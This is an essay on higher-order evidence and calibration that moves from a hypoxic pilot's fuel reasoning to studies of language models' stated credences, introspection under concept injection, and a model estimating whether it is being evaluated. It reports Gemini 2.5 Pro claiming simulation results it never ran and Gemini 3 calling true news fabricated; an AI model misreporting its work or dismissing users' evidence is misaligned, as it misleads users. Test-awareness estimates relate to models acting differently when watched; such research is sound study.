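Suppose Aisha's gauges show 120 litres of fuel, her engine burns 30 litres an hour and the airstrip is three and a half hours away. If the gauges are accurate, these figures entail that she will arrive with 15 litres to spare, so her credence that she has enough fuel, given the figures, is 1. Adding the fact that she is hypoxic doesn't change this, because the figures and that fact together entail everything the figures entail alone. In the version that Schoenfield (2018) discusses in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, the evidence supports the conclusion only to degree 0.99, but the hypoxia still makes no difference because it doesn't affect how much fuel the plane has.

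Conditioning worked in the red lamp case because red light makes beans of other colours more likely to look red. Hypoxia similarly makes a wrong answer more likely, but Aisha already has the figures she based her answer on. To a reasoner who knows what those figures entail, the answer adds no information, so its unreliability doesn't matter.

Yet it seems reckless for Aisha to stay certain. If a hundred hypoxic pilots did sums like hers, about fifty would get them wrong and feel just as sure as the others.

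### Matching confidence to reliability

Calibrationists, who include Adam Elga, Christensen, Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz, think Aisha should lower her credence to 0.5. Schoenfield's *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (2015) defines their view as matching one's credence to one's expected reliability, so if impaired pilots were right 60% of the time, Aisha's credence should be 0.6.

The view fits what most people would want from a pilot with passengers on board. It also applies to people whose reasoning is sound. If someone credibly but wrongly tells a flawless reasoner that she has been drugged, she can't dismiss the claim on the grounds that her reasoning seems convincing, because it would seem convincing either way.

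The figure of 0.6 is right if Aisha thought the two answers equally likely before she did the sum. If she was already 0.8 confident that she had enough fuel, a "yes" from a process that is right 60% of the time should raise her confidence to about 0.86, whereas moving to 0.6 would lower it in response to a favourable answer. The rule must also specify which conclusion gets the 0.6. If it is the one she reached, a pilot who has miscalculated should be 0.6 confident of something her figures refute. If it is the one her figures support, she must identify it before she can apply the rule, which she may be unable to do. Schoenfield's title refers to a dilemma between two versions of the view.

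### Holding firm

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, Titelbaum and Brian Weatherson have defended steadfast views. On these views, Aisha's evidence supports the same conclusion as before the warning, and she should believe it, because facts about her brain have no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank.

The steadfast side can also appeal to accuracy. On Sunday evening, with her mind clear, Aisha can ask what credence she would like to have on Monday if she turns out to be hypoxic. If she has 0.99 credence in whatever the readings support, she will almost certainly have 0.99 credence in something true. With a credence of 0.5, she would lose nearly all the information in her gauges. On grounds of accuracy, a calibrator should even prefer not to find out whether she is impaired, whereas reasoners who update by conditioning never expect more evidence to make them less accurate.

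Schoenfield is not convinced by the obvious reply, as it stands, that nobody can require Aisha to do something hypoxia may prevent. A sports fan's forecasts might be too optimistic half the time, through wishful thinking, and too pessimistic the other half, through fear of disappointment. The fan can't expect to arrive at the credences the evidence supports, but the biased forecasts are still irrational. Besides, Aisha's reasoning was sound, so she could reach the right answer and did.

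### A plan that works only if one can carry it out

Schoenfield's own solution is to distinguish two ways of judging a plan for revising beliefs. We can judge it by what happens if the agent conforms to it, or by what happens if the agent adopts it and tries to follow it. For example, a holiday on the moon would be more exciting than a camping trip, so it would be the better plan if plans always succeeded. But someone who plans to go to the moon will probably spend the holiday at home feeling defeated, so camping is the better plan to adopt.

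The table applies this to Aisha, using expected squared error.

| Aisha's plan for when she is hypoxic | She carries it out perfectly | She tries, but reasons correctly only half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Give 0.99 to whatever the readings support | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Give 0.5 to each answer | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The steadfast plan would give better results if the pilot carried it out correctly, but the calibrationist plan is the better one to adopt because hypoxia may make her fail. If hypoxic pilots were right 60% of the time, trying to follow the steadfast plan would give an expected error of 0.39, compared with 0.24 for assigning a probability of 0.6 to the answer she reached.

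This explains why each side seemed right. The readings do support a credence of 0.99, and a pilot who held it would be in an excellent position, but a pilot who aims for it will end up almost certain of a falsehood half the time. A further question is whether rationality concerns the credence or the plan. Topey (*Best Laid Plans*, 2021) thinks that a single standard is enough, because judging the credence and judging the plan give the same result once we exclude plans that nobody could rely on carrying out.

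### Whether the date makes the difference

Christensen suggested that a better theory of self-locating belief might remove the conflict with conditioning. On Sunday, Aisha can suppose that she will be hypoxic at 10 a.m. on Monday, but this gives her no reason to distrust her reasoning at home. At 10 a.m. on Monday, the same fact applies to the reasoning she is doing at that moment.

Schoenfield considers a version of this in which Aisha's evidence is the self-locating claim "I am impaired now". If she supposed on Sunday that this was true, she would doubt her Sunday reasoning, and conditioning on it would lower her credence about the fuel. But she expects to learn this on Monday, so on Sunday she should plan for the dated fact that she is impaired on Monday, and conditioning on that leaves her steadfast. Similarly, suppose someone thinks on a Sunday that a café is probably open on public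 holidays if it is open today. If they heard on Monday that the café "is open today", they would learn nothing about holidays, since cafés usually open on Mondays.

Topey replies that this misreads Christensen. Aisha never loses track of time, so on Monday she regards "I am hypoxic now" and "Aisha is hypoxic at 10 a.m. on Monday" as equivalent, and it doesn't matter which she learns. Her background knowledge of what time it is has changed since Sunday. Topey therefore proposes that her credence on Monday should match her Sunday credence conditional on having received the readings and the warning and on fourteen hours having passed. Under those conditions, the warning is about her present reasoning, so it can lower her confidence without conflicting with a suitably extended form of conditioning.

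That only allows for calibrating. The rule that Schwarz applied to Sleeping Beauty, which moves old credences forward in time and then conditions on the new evidence, has higher expected accuracy than any other rule that gives one response to each body of evidence. Under this rule, Aisha remains steadfast, because how much fuel she has at 10 a.m. on Monday is not a self-locating question.

Topey answers that Aisha can't use this rule. When Greaves and Wallace argued that conditioning maximises expected accuracy, they excluded the rule "be certain of every truth" because it requires information the agent lacks. Topey also excludes rules that require calculations the agent can't rely on. Aisha can't copy the answer from her Sunday self, because she either never did the calculation on Sunday or can't trust her memory of it while hypoxic. The only steadfast policy open to her is to do the calculation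 on Monday and believe the result, and the table shows that this does worse than a credence of 0.5.

This argument is a strong defence of calibrating but a much weaker explanation in terms of self-location, because it depends almost entirely on the limits on what Aisha can calculate. Christensen's logic puzzle shows this. If the premises entail the student's answer, its probability given the premises is 1, and supposing that it is now Monday, or that the student is drugged at this moment, can't lower it while the laws of probability hold. Topey's Aisha avoids this difficulty only because her evidence makes her conclusion extremely probable without entailing it. The argument about accuracy still applies to the student. Being certain of an answer that has a 50% chance of being right gives an expected squared error of 0.5, against 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. But a student with a credence of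 0.5 is unsure of something that follows logically from what they know, which breaks the laws of probability at a single moment as well as the rule for updating.

Topey's argument also affects the Sleeping Beauty debate. Suppose Aisha knew on Sunday exactly what her gauges would show and that she would be hypoxic. By Monday she would have learned only that time had passed, yet on Topey's view her confidence about the fuel should fall. This contradicts Bradley's claim, illustrated by the rollercoaster, that just reaching a moment one expected never changes beliefs about the rest of the world. Halfers who rely on that claim would need another argument.

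In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (2025), Schoenfield doubts that Aisha has lost information the way the diner who forgot her spaghetti did, because it is hard to name anything Aisha needs for her conclusion that she knew before the warning but not after it. For example, she still knows where the dials are pointing.

### One's own reasoning as a gauge

The same paper discusses why Aisha can't treat her reasoning as one more instrument. If an instrument gives the right answer with probability r, whether that answer is "yes" or "no", then a "yes" from it has a Bayes factor of r/(1 − r). When r is 0.5, the factor is 1, so an instrument no better than chance leaves her credence unchanged. Treating her reasoning this way gives the calibrationist answer by ordinary conditioning. But Aisha also has the gauge readings, and if she knows what they support, the result of her sum adds nothing.

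For the instrument to matter, Aisha has to start out unsure what the readings support, with a credence of 0.5 that they support "enough fuel". Most calibrationists also hold that her credence about the fuel should follow her credence about what the evidence supports, so her credence that she has enough fuel, given the readings alone, should also be 0.5. The readings alone then don't support the conclusion that she has enough fuel. If she realises this, she can't sensibly judge that they do, so the instrument has nothing left to measure.

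Schoenfield avoids the problem by distinguishing two kinds of credence in one person. An instantaneous credence is what someone would report within a few seconds, and a reflective credence is what they would reach after careful thought. Aisha's instantaneous credence starts at 0.5 and rises when she finishes the sum, because she treats her reflective credence as an expert's opinion. When she hears about the hypoxia, she stops regarding that expert as reliable, and her instantaneous credence returns to 0.5. Both changes happen by conditioning, and the approach also works for the logic puzzle because instantaneous credences don't take every logical consequence into account.

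Her reflective credences still don't follow conditioning, since no amount of thought will restore her confidence while she is in the air. Schoenfield offers the model as a description of what people do when they give up a belief this way, and doesn't claim that it applies to an ideal reasoner. But it is a natural model for a computer program, which can have a credence about how a check will turn out before running it, and can then learn the result like any other fact.

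### Being wrong about what one has learned

Aisha trusted her readings and doubted the conclusions she drew from them, but an agent can also be wrong about what the readings were. The accuracy argument for conditioning assumes that the agent is sure beforehand that it will learn a claim exactly when the claim is true. Schoenfield proves that without this assumption, the rule that maximises expected accuracy is to condition on having learned the claim. The prisoner broke this rule when he conditioned on "B will die" and ignored that the jailer had chosen to tell him so.

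The correction is useful only if the agent can tell what it has learned. *Updating for Externalists* (Gallow, 2018) discusses philosophers who deny that an agent always can, because its total evidence may leave open what its total evidence is. *Updating Without Evidence* (Isaacs and Russell, 2022) uses Timothy Williamson's example of a clock with one hand and no markings. Suppose the hand can be in any of twelve positions, and an observer is equally likely to judge its position correctly, one place too early or one place too late. If the hand is at 2, the observer's evidence is that it is at 1, 2 or 3. Each position gives different evidence, so someone who conditioned on "my evidence is that it is at 1, 2 or 3" would know that the hand was at 2. An observer with this eyesight could not follow such a rule reliably, and can be certain of following only rules that ignore the clock.

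Isaacs and Russell therefore allow an agent to plan to follow any rule, and judge the plan by its likely results, as Schoenfield did with the pilot. In their simplest models, the agent guesses which state the world is in and adopts the credences its rule prescribes for that state. For each guess, the best rule prescribes the probability of each state given that the agent made that guess. In the clock example, someone who guesses that the hand is at 2 should give a credence of 1/3 to each of 1, 2 and 3. Ordinary conditioning prescribes the same credences when the hand is at 2, so planning to condition is still best.

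It is not best in their next case. You are waiting in a café for an old friend, and the next person through the door is equally likely to be the friend or a similar-looking stranger. You always recognise the friend, but half the time you mistake the stranger for the friend, and you can't tell from the feeling of recognition that you have made a mistake. One plan treats seeing the friend as conclusive evidence and seeing the stranger as no evidence, so you would become certain in the first case and stay at 1/2 in the second. The table gives your final credence in "friend" under three plans.

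| Plan | Friend arrives (probability 1/2) | Stranger, taken for the friend (1/4) | Stranger, not taken for the friend (1/4) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain if it is the friend, otherwise 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.31 |
| Stay at 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Best plan | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.17 |

The tempting plan does worse than never updating. Under the best plan, if the person looks like your friend, your credence that it is your friend should be 2/3, because that impression is correct two thirds of the time. Otherwise, you should be certain that it is a stranger. In the first case, your credence changes even though you have become certain of nothing, as in Jeffrey's candlelight example. Jeffrey took the new credences as given, but Isaacs and Russell derive them from error rates.

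They also prove when conditioning on a partition is the best plan in such models. The agent must never mistake one alternative for another, and its guesses must carry no information about anything except which alternative is true. The log-line calculation assumed both conditions. If the agent registered the wrong reading one time in twenty, it would register "production" with probability 0.86 on a live system and 0.32 in a test, so its credence in being live should rise to 0.40 instead of 0.43.

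Accuracy doesn't always settle which plan is best, because different measures of accuracy can favor different plans. Suppose a musician's sibling can only be certain that the musician will get into a conservatoire, certain that they won't, or 50% confident that they will. The musician then wins a competition whose winners get in 90% of the time. Measured by squared error, certainty that the musician will get in has an expected error of 0.1, which is better than the 0.25 for 50% confidence. On a logarithmic measure, 50% confidence is better, because being certain of something false counts as an infinite error.

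Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, objects that all three of the sibling's options are wrong, because the evidence supports 0.9. He argues that being unable to hold the credence one's evidence supports is a failure of rationality, unlike having an imperfect thermometer. He also doubts that every way of updating amounts to applying a rule to a guess. Isaacs and Russell answer part of this in advance by saying that the guess can be a mere aid to calculation rather than a real mental event. They compare their project to designing a robot from imperfect parts. Schwarz's distinction matters less for that purpose, because an engineer who can't replace a part needs the best policy for a machine that contains it.

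### The program and the machine that runs it

An impaired reasoner may also make mistakes when working out such a policy. Answering a reader's question about logical induction, Demski explained that a logical inductor eventually comes to trust its own reasoning as mathematically defined, but doesn't extend the same trust to whatever its computer outputs tomorrow, since a cosmic ray might corrupt the computation.

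On Sunday, Aisha could make the same distinction between the correct answer to a fuel calculation and the answer her brain will produce at altitude, and use it to decide how far to trust the second. The distinction helps less on Monday, when she has to discount the answer using the brain she distrusts. While hypoxic, she is more likely to be able to apply a simple rule made in advance, such as treating every fuel calculation as worthless once the oxygen alarm sounds, than a formula.

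As with Freya's forty inspections, repeating the calculation helps only if the errors are independent. Suppose an operator warns an AI agent that, because of a hardware fault, its yes-or-no checks are right only 60% of the time, and the agent thought "yes" and "no" equally likely beforehand. One "yes" justifies a credence of 0.6. If a second machine with independent errors also returns "yes", the odds rise to 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a credence of 0.69. Ten independent "yes" answers would justify 0.98, but ten runs on one machine whose fault produces the same error every time justify no more than 0.6. At Aisha's 50% accuracy, even independent repetitions provide no evidence, and she would do better to read her gauges to ground control and ask someone there to do the calculation.

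## Claude Opus 4.7 estimates whether it is being tested: what a model's stated credences are worth

Before an operator can discount an agent's answers for a fault, they have to measure how often the fault makes those answers wrong. Language models will state a probability about their own situation when asked, and the listener has to decide how much to trust it. In 2026, for example, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, published a conversation in which they asked the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.7, for its credence that the conversation was part of an evaluation and not ordinary use.

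The model started with a prior of 5 to 10% that it was being tested, reasoning that evaluations are a small fraction of all sessions. It then weighed features of the conversation and raised its estimate to about 35%. The user described three variants with different settings and asked for a credence in each. The user then asked for an estimate based on counting conversations, and finally for a single number the model would stand by.

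| Stage of the conversation | Stated credence in "evaluation" |
|---|---|
| Prior | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| First answer | 0.35 |
| Three variants | 0.65, 0.55 and 0.10 |
| Simple count of instances | about 0.999 |
| Count within a narrower class | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Final answer | 0.45 |

### Adding points and multiplying odds

A credence of 0.05 is odds of 1 to 19, and 0.35 is odds of 7 to 13. Moving from the first to the second requires a Bayes factor of about 10 for the conversation as a whole. Starting from 0.10, the factor is about 5. The model's first answer therefore implied that such a conversation was 5 to 10 times as likely in an evaluation as in ordinary use. That may be reasonable, but the model never stated it, and only listed considerations on each side without giving a likelihood for any of them.

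For the variants, Claude Opus 4.7 did estimate how much each change mattered, but in percentage points (30 up, 20 up and 25 down). The same evidence shifts a probability by a different number of points depending on where it starts. In odds, the three changes are factors of about 3.4, 2.3 and 1/5. An agent that started at 0.05 and met the first change should move to 0.15, but adding 30 points would take it to 0.35. Adding 30 points to 0.80 gives 1.10, and subtracting 25 points from 0.20 gives a negative number, neither of which can be a probability.

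The user also asked whether the model's answers were consistent with one another. The model pointed out that subtracting 0.20, the effect of the change, from its 0.55 for the second variant gave 0.35, its first answer. This check could not have failed, because the model had reached 0.55 by adding 0.20 to 0.35.

### Which conversations to count

The model reached 0.999 by counting instances, as one would under the self-indication assumption. It guessed that 10 to 100 ordinary conversations a year contain the user's question and that evaluations contain it about a thousand times as often. Halfers and thirders have no disagreement here, because the evaluations and the ordinary conversations all happen in the same world. The difficulty is deciding which conversations to count.

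The model estimated that evaluations made up 5 to 10% of all sessions, 99.9% of sessions containing the question, and about half of those that also had a similar background. This is the reference-class problem. Any case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, so someone has to choose a class before counting can give an answer.

A Bayesian would use the narrowest reference class because it takes account of all the evidence. Each narrowing then conditions on more evidence and has its own Bayes factor. But narrow classes contain few recorded cases, and the narrowest contains only the current conversation, so judgement has to replace counting. Claude Opus 4.7 also chose a narrower class and defended the choice sensibly.

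When the steps are written as Bayes factors, though, the model's figures are inconsistent. Raising a prior of 5 to 10% to 0.999 requires a factor of between 9,000 and 19,000 from the question alone. Lowering 0.999 to about a half requires a factor of roughly 1/1,000 from the background. One of the three variants removed most of that background, so by its own figures the model should have put that variant close to 0.999, but it had put it at only 0.55. The two calculations differ by a factor of several hundred in the weight they give to much the same evidence. No figures supported the correction from 0.999 to about a half, which happened to end near the first answer.

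One transcript is only an illustration. The user published it because it was interesting, which favours striking answers, and another run of the same model might have produced different numbers. The user had also told the model to commit to figures and to be willing to call its earlier answer overconfident or underconfident, and it then called 0.35 underconfident. A single outcome can't show that a credence of 0.45 was wrong, so judging such numbers takes experiments with many questions.

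### Bets against a model's probabilities

Numbers between 0 and 1 are credences only if they at least roughly obey the laws of probability. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for violations by trying to construct bets that would guarantee a model a loss. They asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked three requirements. The probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives that cover every possibility must sum to 1. Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. An event must be at least as probable as any event that entails it, so a film must be at least as likely to score 90% or more with reviewers as 95% or more.

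When the researchers asked about each event in a separate chat, they could construct such bets in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and requirement. When they asked about all the events in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Their explanation is that a model that can see its earlier answers can make the later ones fit. Consistency within one conversation is therefore weak evidence that a model has a stable opinion. Someone who wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.7 had a stable credence of 0.45 would have to ask again in a fresh session.

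A present credence must also equal its expected future credence, a requirement statisticians call the martingale property. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this by having the model Llama 3.1 8B answer each multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its previous answers in view, and recording the probability it gave to each option at every step. The model received no outside information, so on average the probabilities should have stayed where they began. Instead, they drifted over about the first five answers and then settled.

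The drift affected the model's accuracy. On one set of common-sense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked once, but its long sequences of answers gave the right result only 50% of the time. This returned to 78% when the researchers first showed it five answers it had given independently. The five answers also reduced the drift, but on the same questions they increased the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.13 to 0.20. Kim and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't guarantee calibration, the match between how confident a source is and how often it is right.

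### How far evidence moves the numbers

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured updating directly. They didn't ask the models for numbers. They used the probabilities that a model assigns to possible continuations of a text, and computed three of them in separate runs: how probable each hypothesis was before the evidence, how probable the evidence was under each hypothesis, and how probable each hypothesis was afterwards. For any two hypotheses, Bayes' theorem then requires that

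change in log odds = log of the Bayes factor.

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two sides of this equation across 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and earlier conversation. It ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters, and it closely tracked the logarithm of model size.

A model that always moved its log odds by a third of the right amount would still have a perfect correlation of 1, so Imran and colleagues also report the slope. It should be 1, but was between about 0.30 and 0.48 for the ten models they tabulate. At a slope of 0.48, a Bayes factor of 3 has the effect of a factor of 1.7, so the agent reading "production" in its log would go from 0.2 to 0.30 instead of 0.43. The models updated in the right direction in only 64 to 76% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

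These were all base models, which lack the further training that turns a model into an assistant, and they were far smaller than today's leading systems. Imran and colleagues add that the probability a model assigns to a string of words may not be a good measure of a belief it acts on.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) applied the same coefficient to larger models trained to follow instructions. It compared the beliefs a model stated when asked with those that a linear probe (a simple statistical classifier) could read from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. In one of the games, a model played repeatedly against an opponent of one of two types and had to work out the opponent's type from its moves.

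The beliefs read from the activations were more accurate than the stated ones for four of the five hidden facts. They also followed Bayes' theorem better at first, but their coefficient fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, and by the third turn in two more complex games. For Llama 3.1 70B, the slope began near 1 and then fell below it. An ideal reasoner's would not decline, because a given move is equally strong evidence in every round.

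The models didn't fully act on either kind of belief. Choosing the best reply to the belief in the activations would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games, and the models also underused their stated beliefs. What a probe finds may not be a belief, since the researchers trained the probes on the right answers, but the comparison of payoffs holds either way. A stated credence may be a poor guide to both the information a model has and how it will act.

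Other models err in the opposite direction. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models choose batches of experiments in protein design, chemistry and materials science. Another model estimated their beliefs from their written reasoning. The models violated the martingale property. Their high credences tended to fall and their low ones to rise, which means they were overreacting to new data, most of all to the first batch.

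Measurement error can produce the same pattern, so Akke and colleagues corrected for it. Suppose an agent's credence is always 0.5, but each reading of it comes out at 0.4 or 0.6 by chance. After a reading of 0.6, the next averages 0.5, so the agent appears to retreat from high credences although its credence never changed. The models still overreacted after the correction. Small base models update too little, and leading models update too much on a few noisy results, so no single adjustment will turn a model's numbers into good credences.

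Written reasoning helps a great deal when the problem is fully specified. Filbry and colleagues gave models an invented world with eight classes of protein, the prior probability of each class, and the exact probabilities of every experimental result. Models' answers were far from the correct posterior without written reasoning, but recent models came very close with it in the simpler version of the task. In a harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for simulation but reported the output of simulations it had never run. When the researchers let it run code, it ran the simulations and came close to the right answer.

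Claude Opus 4.7 could likewise have avoided adding percentage points by writing its estimates as odds and multiplying them in a short program. But in the protein task, the researchers supplied the likelihoods. Here, nobody had told the model how often conversations like this one occur in evaluations and in ordinary sessions, and it could not have worked out those frequencies through better arithmetic.

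### Confidence in its own answers

Calibration is easier to test where someone can check the answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved mathematical conjectures, all in geometric analysis, that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and to state its chance for each. The model then tried to settle them. After the researchers removed conjectures that were already settled or badly stated, 87 remained.

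| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.59 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.60 to 0.69 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 1 | 0 |

The model settled nine open conjectures, but its stated chances of success implied about 54. Its average estimate was 0.62 and its success rate was 0.10. Its mean squared error was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 0.5 every time. Some of the gap may come from how the list was made, since a model that picks the problems it is most hopeful about will pick many it has overrated.

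The stated chances were still informative. If we pick one conjecture that the model settled and one that it didn't, the settled one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time. A mathematician can therefore treat the stated chance as evidence about success rather than as the probability of success. The model stated a chance of 0.80 or more for three of the nine successes and six of the 78 failures, so a number that high has a Bayes factor of (3/9)/(6/78), or about 4.3. Multiplying the overall odds of 9 to 78 by this factor gives a one in three chance of success. The factor is rough because there are so few cases, but one in three is a much better estimate than 0.8.

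Models do better on some other tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some whose answers they had no way of knowing. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% has an expected squared error of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five of the models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent model, came last with 0.367.

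*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found small gaps between confidence and accuracy in text annotation, typically 0.066 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that, on questions that required searching for evidence, GPT-5.6-sol was about 98% confident on average but right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. Across models from six companies, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more.

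Good calibration on one task doesn't carry over to the next. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was unrelated to accuracy or was higher when they were wrong. The models differed reliably in their average confidence, so a stated confidence level mostly indicated which model had answered.

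*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave an answer more confidence when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was near zero when the answer appeared as the user's and as high as 60% when it appeared as the model's. This is a reason to distrust a model's review of its own earlier estimate, such as the consistency check on 0.35.

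### Noticing a planted concept

When a model is tested for calibration, it judges how likely its answers are to be correct. It can do this partly from the difficulty of the question, as an outsider would. To introspect, it would have to report on what is happening inside it. Introspection is hard to test because a model can produce a plausible description of its own thinking from people's descriptions of theirs in its training data.

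In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) dealt with this by creating an internal fact for the model to report. He recorded a Claude model's activations when he asked it about a word such as "bread", subtracted its average activations for other words, and used the difference as a representation of the concept. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, added the representation in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model first reported an injected thought and then named the concept.

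At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and it never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. A general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result, because injection didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. A tendency to talk about the concept doesn't explain it either, because the rate was still 18% when the instructions let the model discuss any concept it liked after answering no.

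In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Depending on where in the network they injected the concept, Qwen3-235B detected the injection in 4 to 54% of coherent trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 4 to 32%. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). Both were much worse at naming the concept, and never got above 14%. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models can detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then make up an answer.

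They also found that injection could produce other false reports. At one setting, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than that, so the false reports don't account for the whole effect. But they do make a "yes" harder to interpret.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that two explanations fit Lindsey's result equally well. In his experiment, the model's state was unusual exactly when someone had tampered with its activations, so a "yes" could mean that the model had detected the tampering or only that it had detected something unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations alone but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injected thought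 in these trials too. Neither could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart, even when "the text was manipulated" was one of the options. Singh and colleagues accept that the models may still be capable of introspection, but the results show that detecting injections isn't enough to establish it.

The mechanism appears to be more than a bias towards one answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection in Gemma 3 27B to two groups of internal features. One group responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses a second group that otherwise makes the model answer no. The ability depends on training. Before its assistant training, the model claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. After training, at one injection strength, the figures were 10.8% and zero. When the researchers removed the internal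 direction associated with refusing requests, the figures rose to 63.8% and 7.3%. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites a further experiment in which models could report an injection that had ended before anyone asked them about it.

### Using a self-report as evidence

Whatever the mechanism, a self-report with known error rates can serve as evidence like any other reading. Suppose an operator gives credence 0.1 to the possibility that someone has tampered with a model's activations, and asks the model. The Bayes factor of a "yes" is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For Gemma with refusal removed, that is 0.638/0.073, or about 8.7, and the odds become

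(1 : 9) × 8.7 = 0.97 : 1,

which is a credence of 0.49. A "no" has a Bayes factor of (1 − 0.638)/(1 − 0.073), or 0.39, and lowers the credence to 0.04.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Credence after "yes" | Credence after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B before assistant training | about 40% | 42.3% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% | taken as 1% | 0.69 | 0.08 |

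The base model's answer is useless as evidence of whether an injection occurred, even though it catches twice as many injections as Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Opus 4.1 rarely says "yes" without cause, so a "yes" from it is strong evidence of an injection. Its "no" is weak evidence because it misses about four injections in five. An operator who wants reassurance that nobody has tampered with the system would learn more from the modified Gemma.

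The 1% false-alarm rate in the last row is an assumption. Claude Opus 4.1 gave no false alarms in 100 trials, but a rate of zero would make the operator certain of tampering after one "yes". If the true rate were 3%, about one set of 100 trials in twenty would still have no false alarms, and the credence after a "yes" would be 0.43 instead of 0.69. The wording of the question matters more. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without. That is a Bayes factor of 2.1, which would raise the operator's credence from 0.10 to 0.19.

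The objection from Singh and colleagues also changes the calculation, because a false-alarm rate depends on what else might be happening. Suppose the operator gives 0.1 to tampering, 0.2 to a strange prompt and 0.7 to neither, and that a strange prompt makes the modified Gemma say yes half the time (a figure invented for this example). The total probability of a "yes" is then 0.064 + 0.100 + 0.051 = 0.215. After a "yes", the credence in tampering rises only to 0.30, and a strange prompt becomes the most likely explanation at 0.47. Asking again would add little, since the same prompt would probably cause the same answer.

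An operator could treat Claude Opus 4.7's 0.45 in this way too, by asking the model the same question in many sessions known to be either evaluations or ordinary use. Suppose it answered between 0.4 and 0.5 in 12% of the evaluations and 6% of the ordinary sessions. An answer of 0.45 would then have a Bayes factor of 2 in favor of an evaluation, and a prior of 5 to 10% should rise to between 10 and 18%. The model could correct its own first impression in the same way if someone told it the rates, much as calibrationists would have the pilot do, but it can't work them out from a single conversation.

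## Gemini 3 and the current year: a model that took true reports for fiction

A model's belief about the current year is easier to check than its belief about whether it is being tested, because anyone can look up the date. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. The model insisted that it was 2024. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, and it called them fabricated, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes Karpathy's complaint that the model even pointed to supposed signs that real Wikipedia entries were machine-made.

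Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the headlines, accepted the date and apologised, writing "My internal clock was wrong." The "clock" was only its training data, which stopped at about the start of 2025.

Gemini 2.5 had made the same mistake in April 2025. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, describes how a user's script printed dates from 2025 and the model attributed them to a faulty system clock. When the user told it that the date was 3 April 2025, its written reasoning included the possibilities of a typo, a sincere mistake, a test of its knowledge and a wrongly set clock, but never the possibility that the user was right. Another participant warned that someone fixing a real fault could waste time looking for a clock error that didn't exist.

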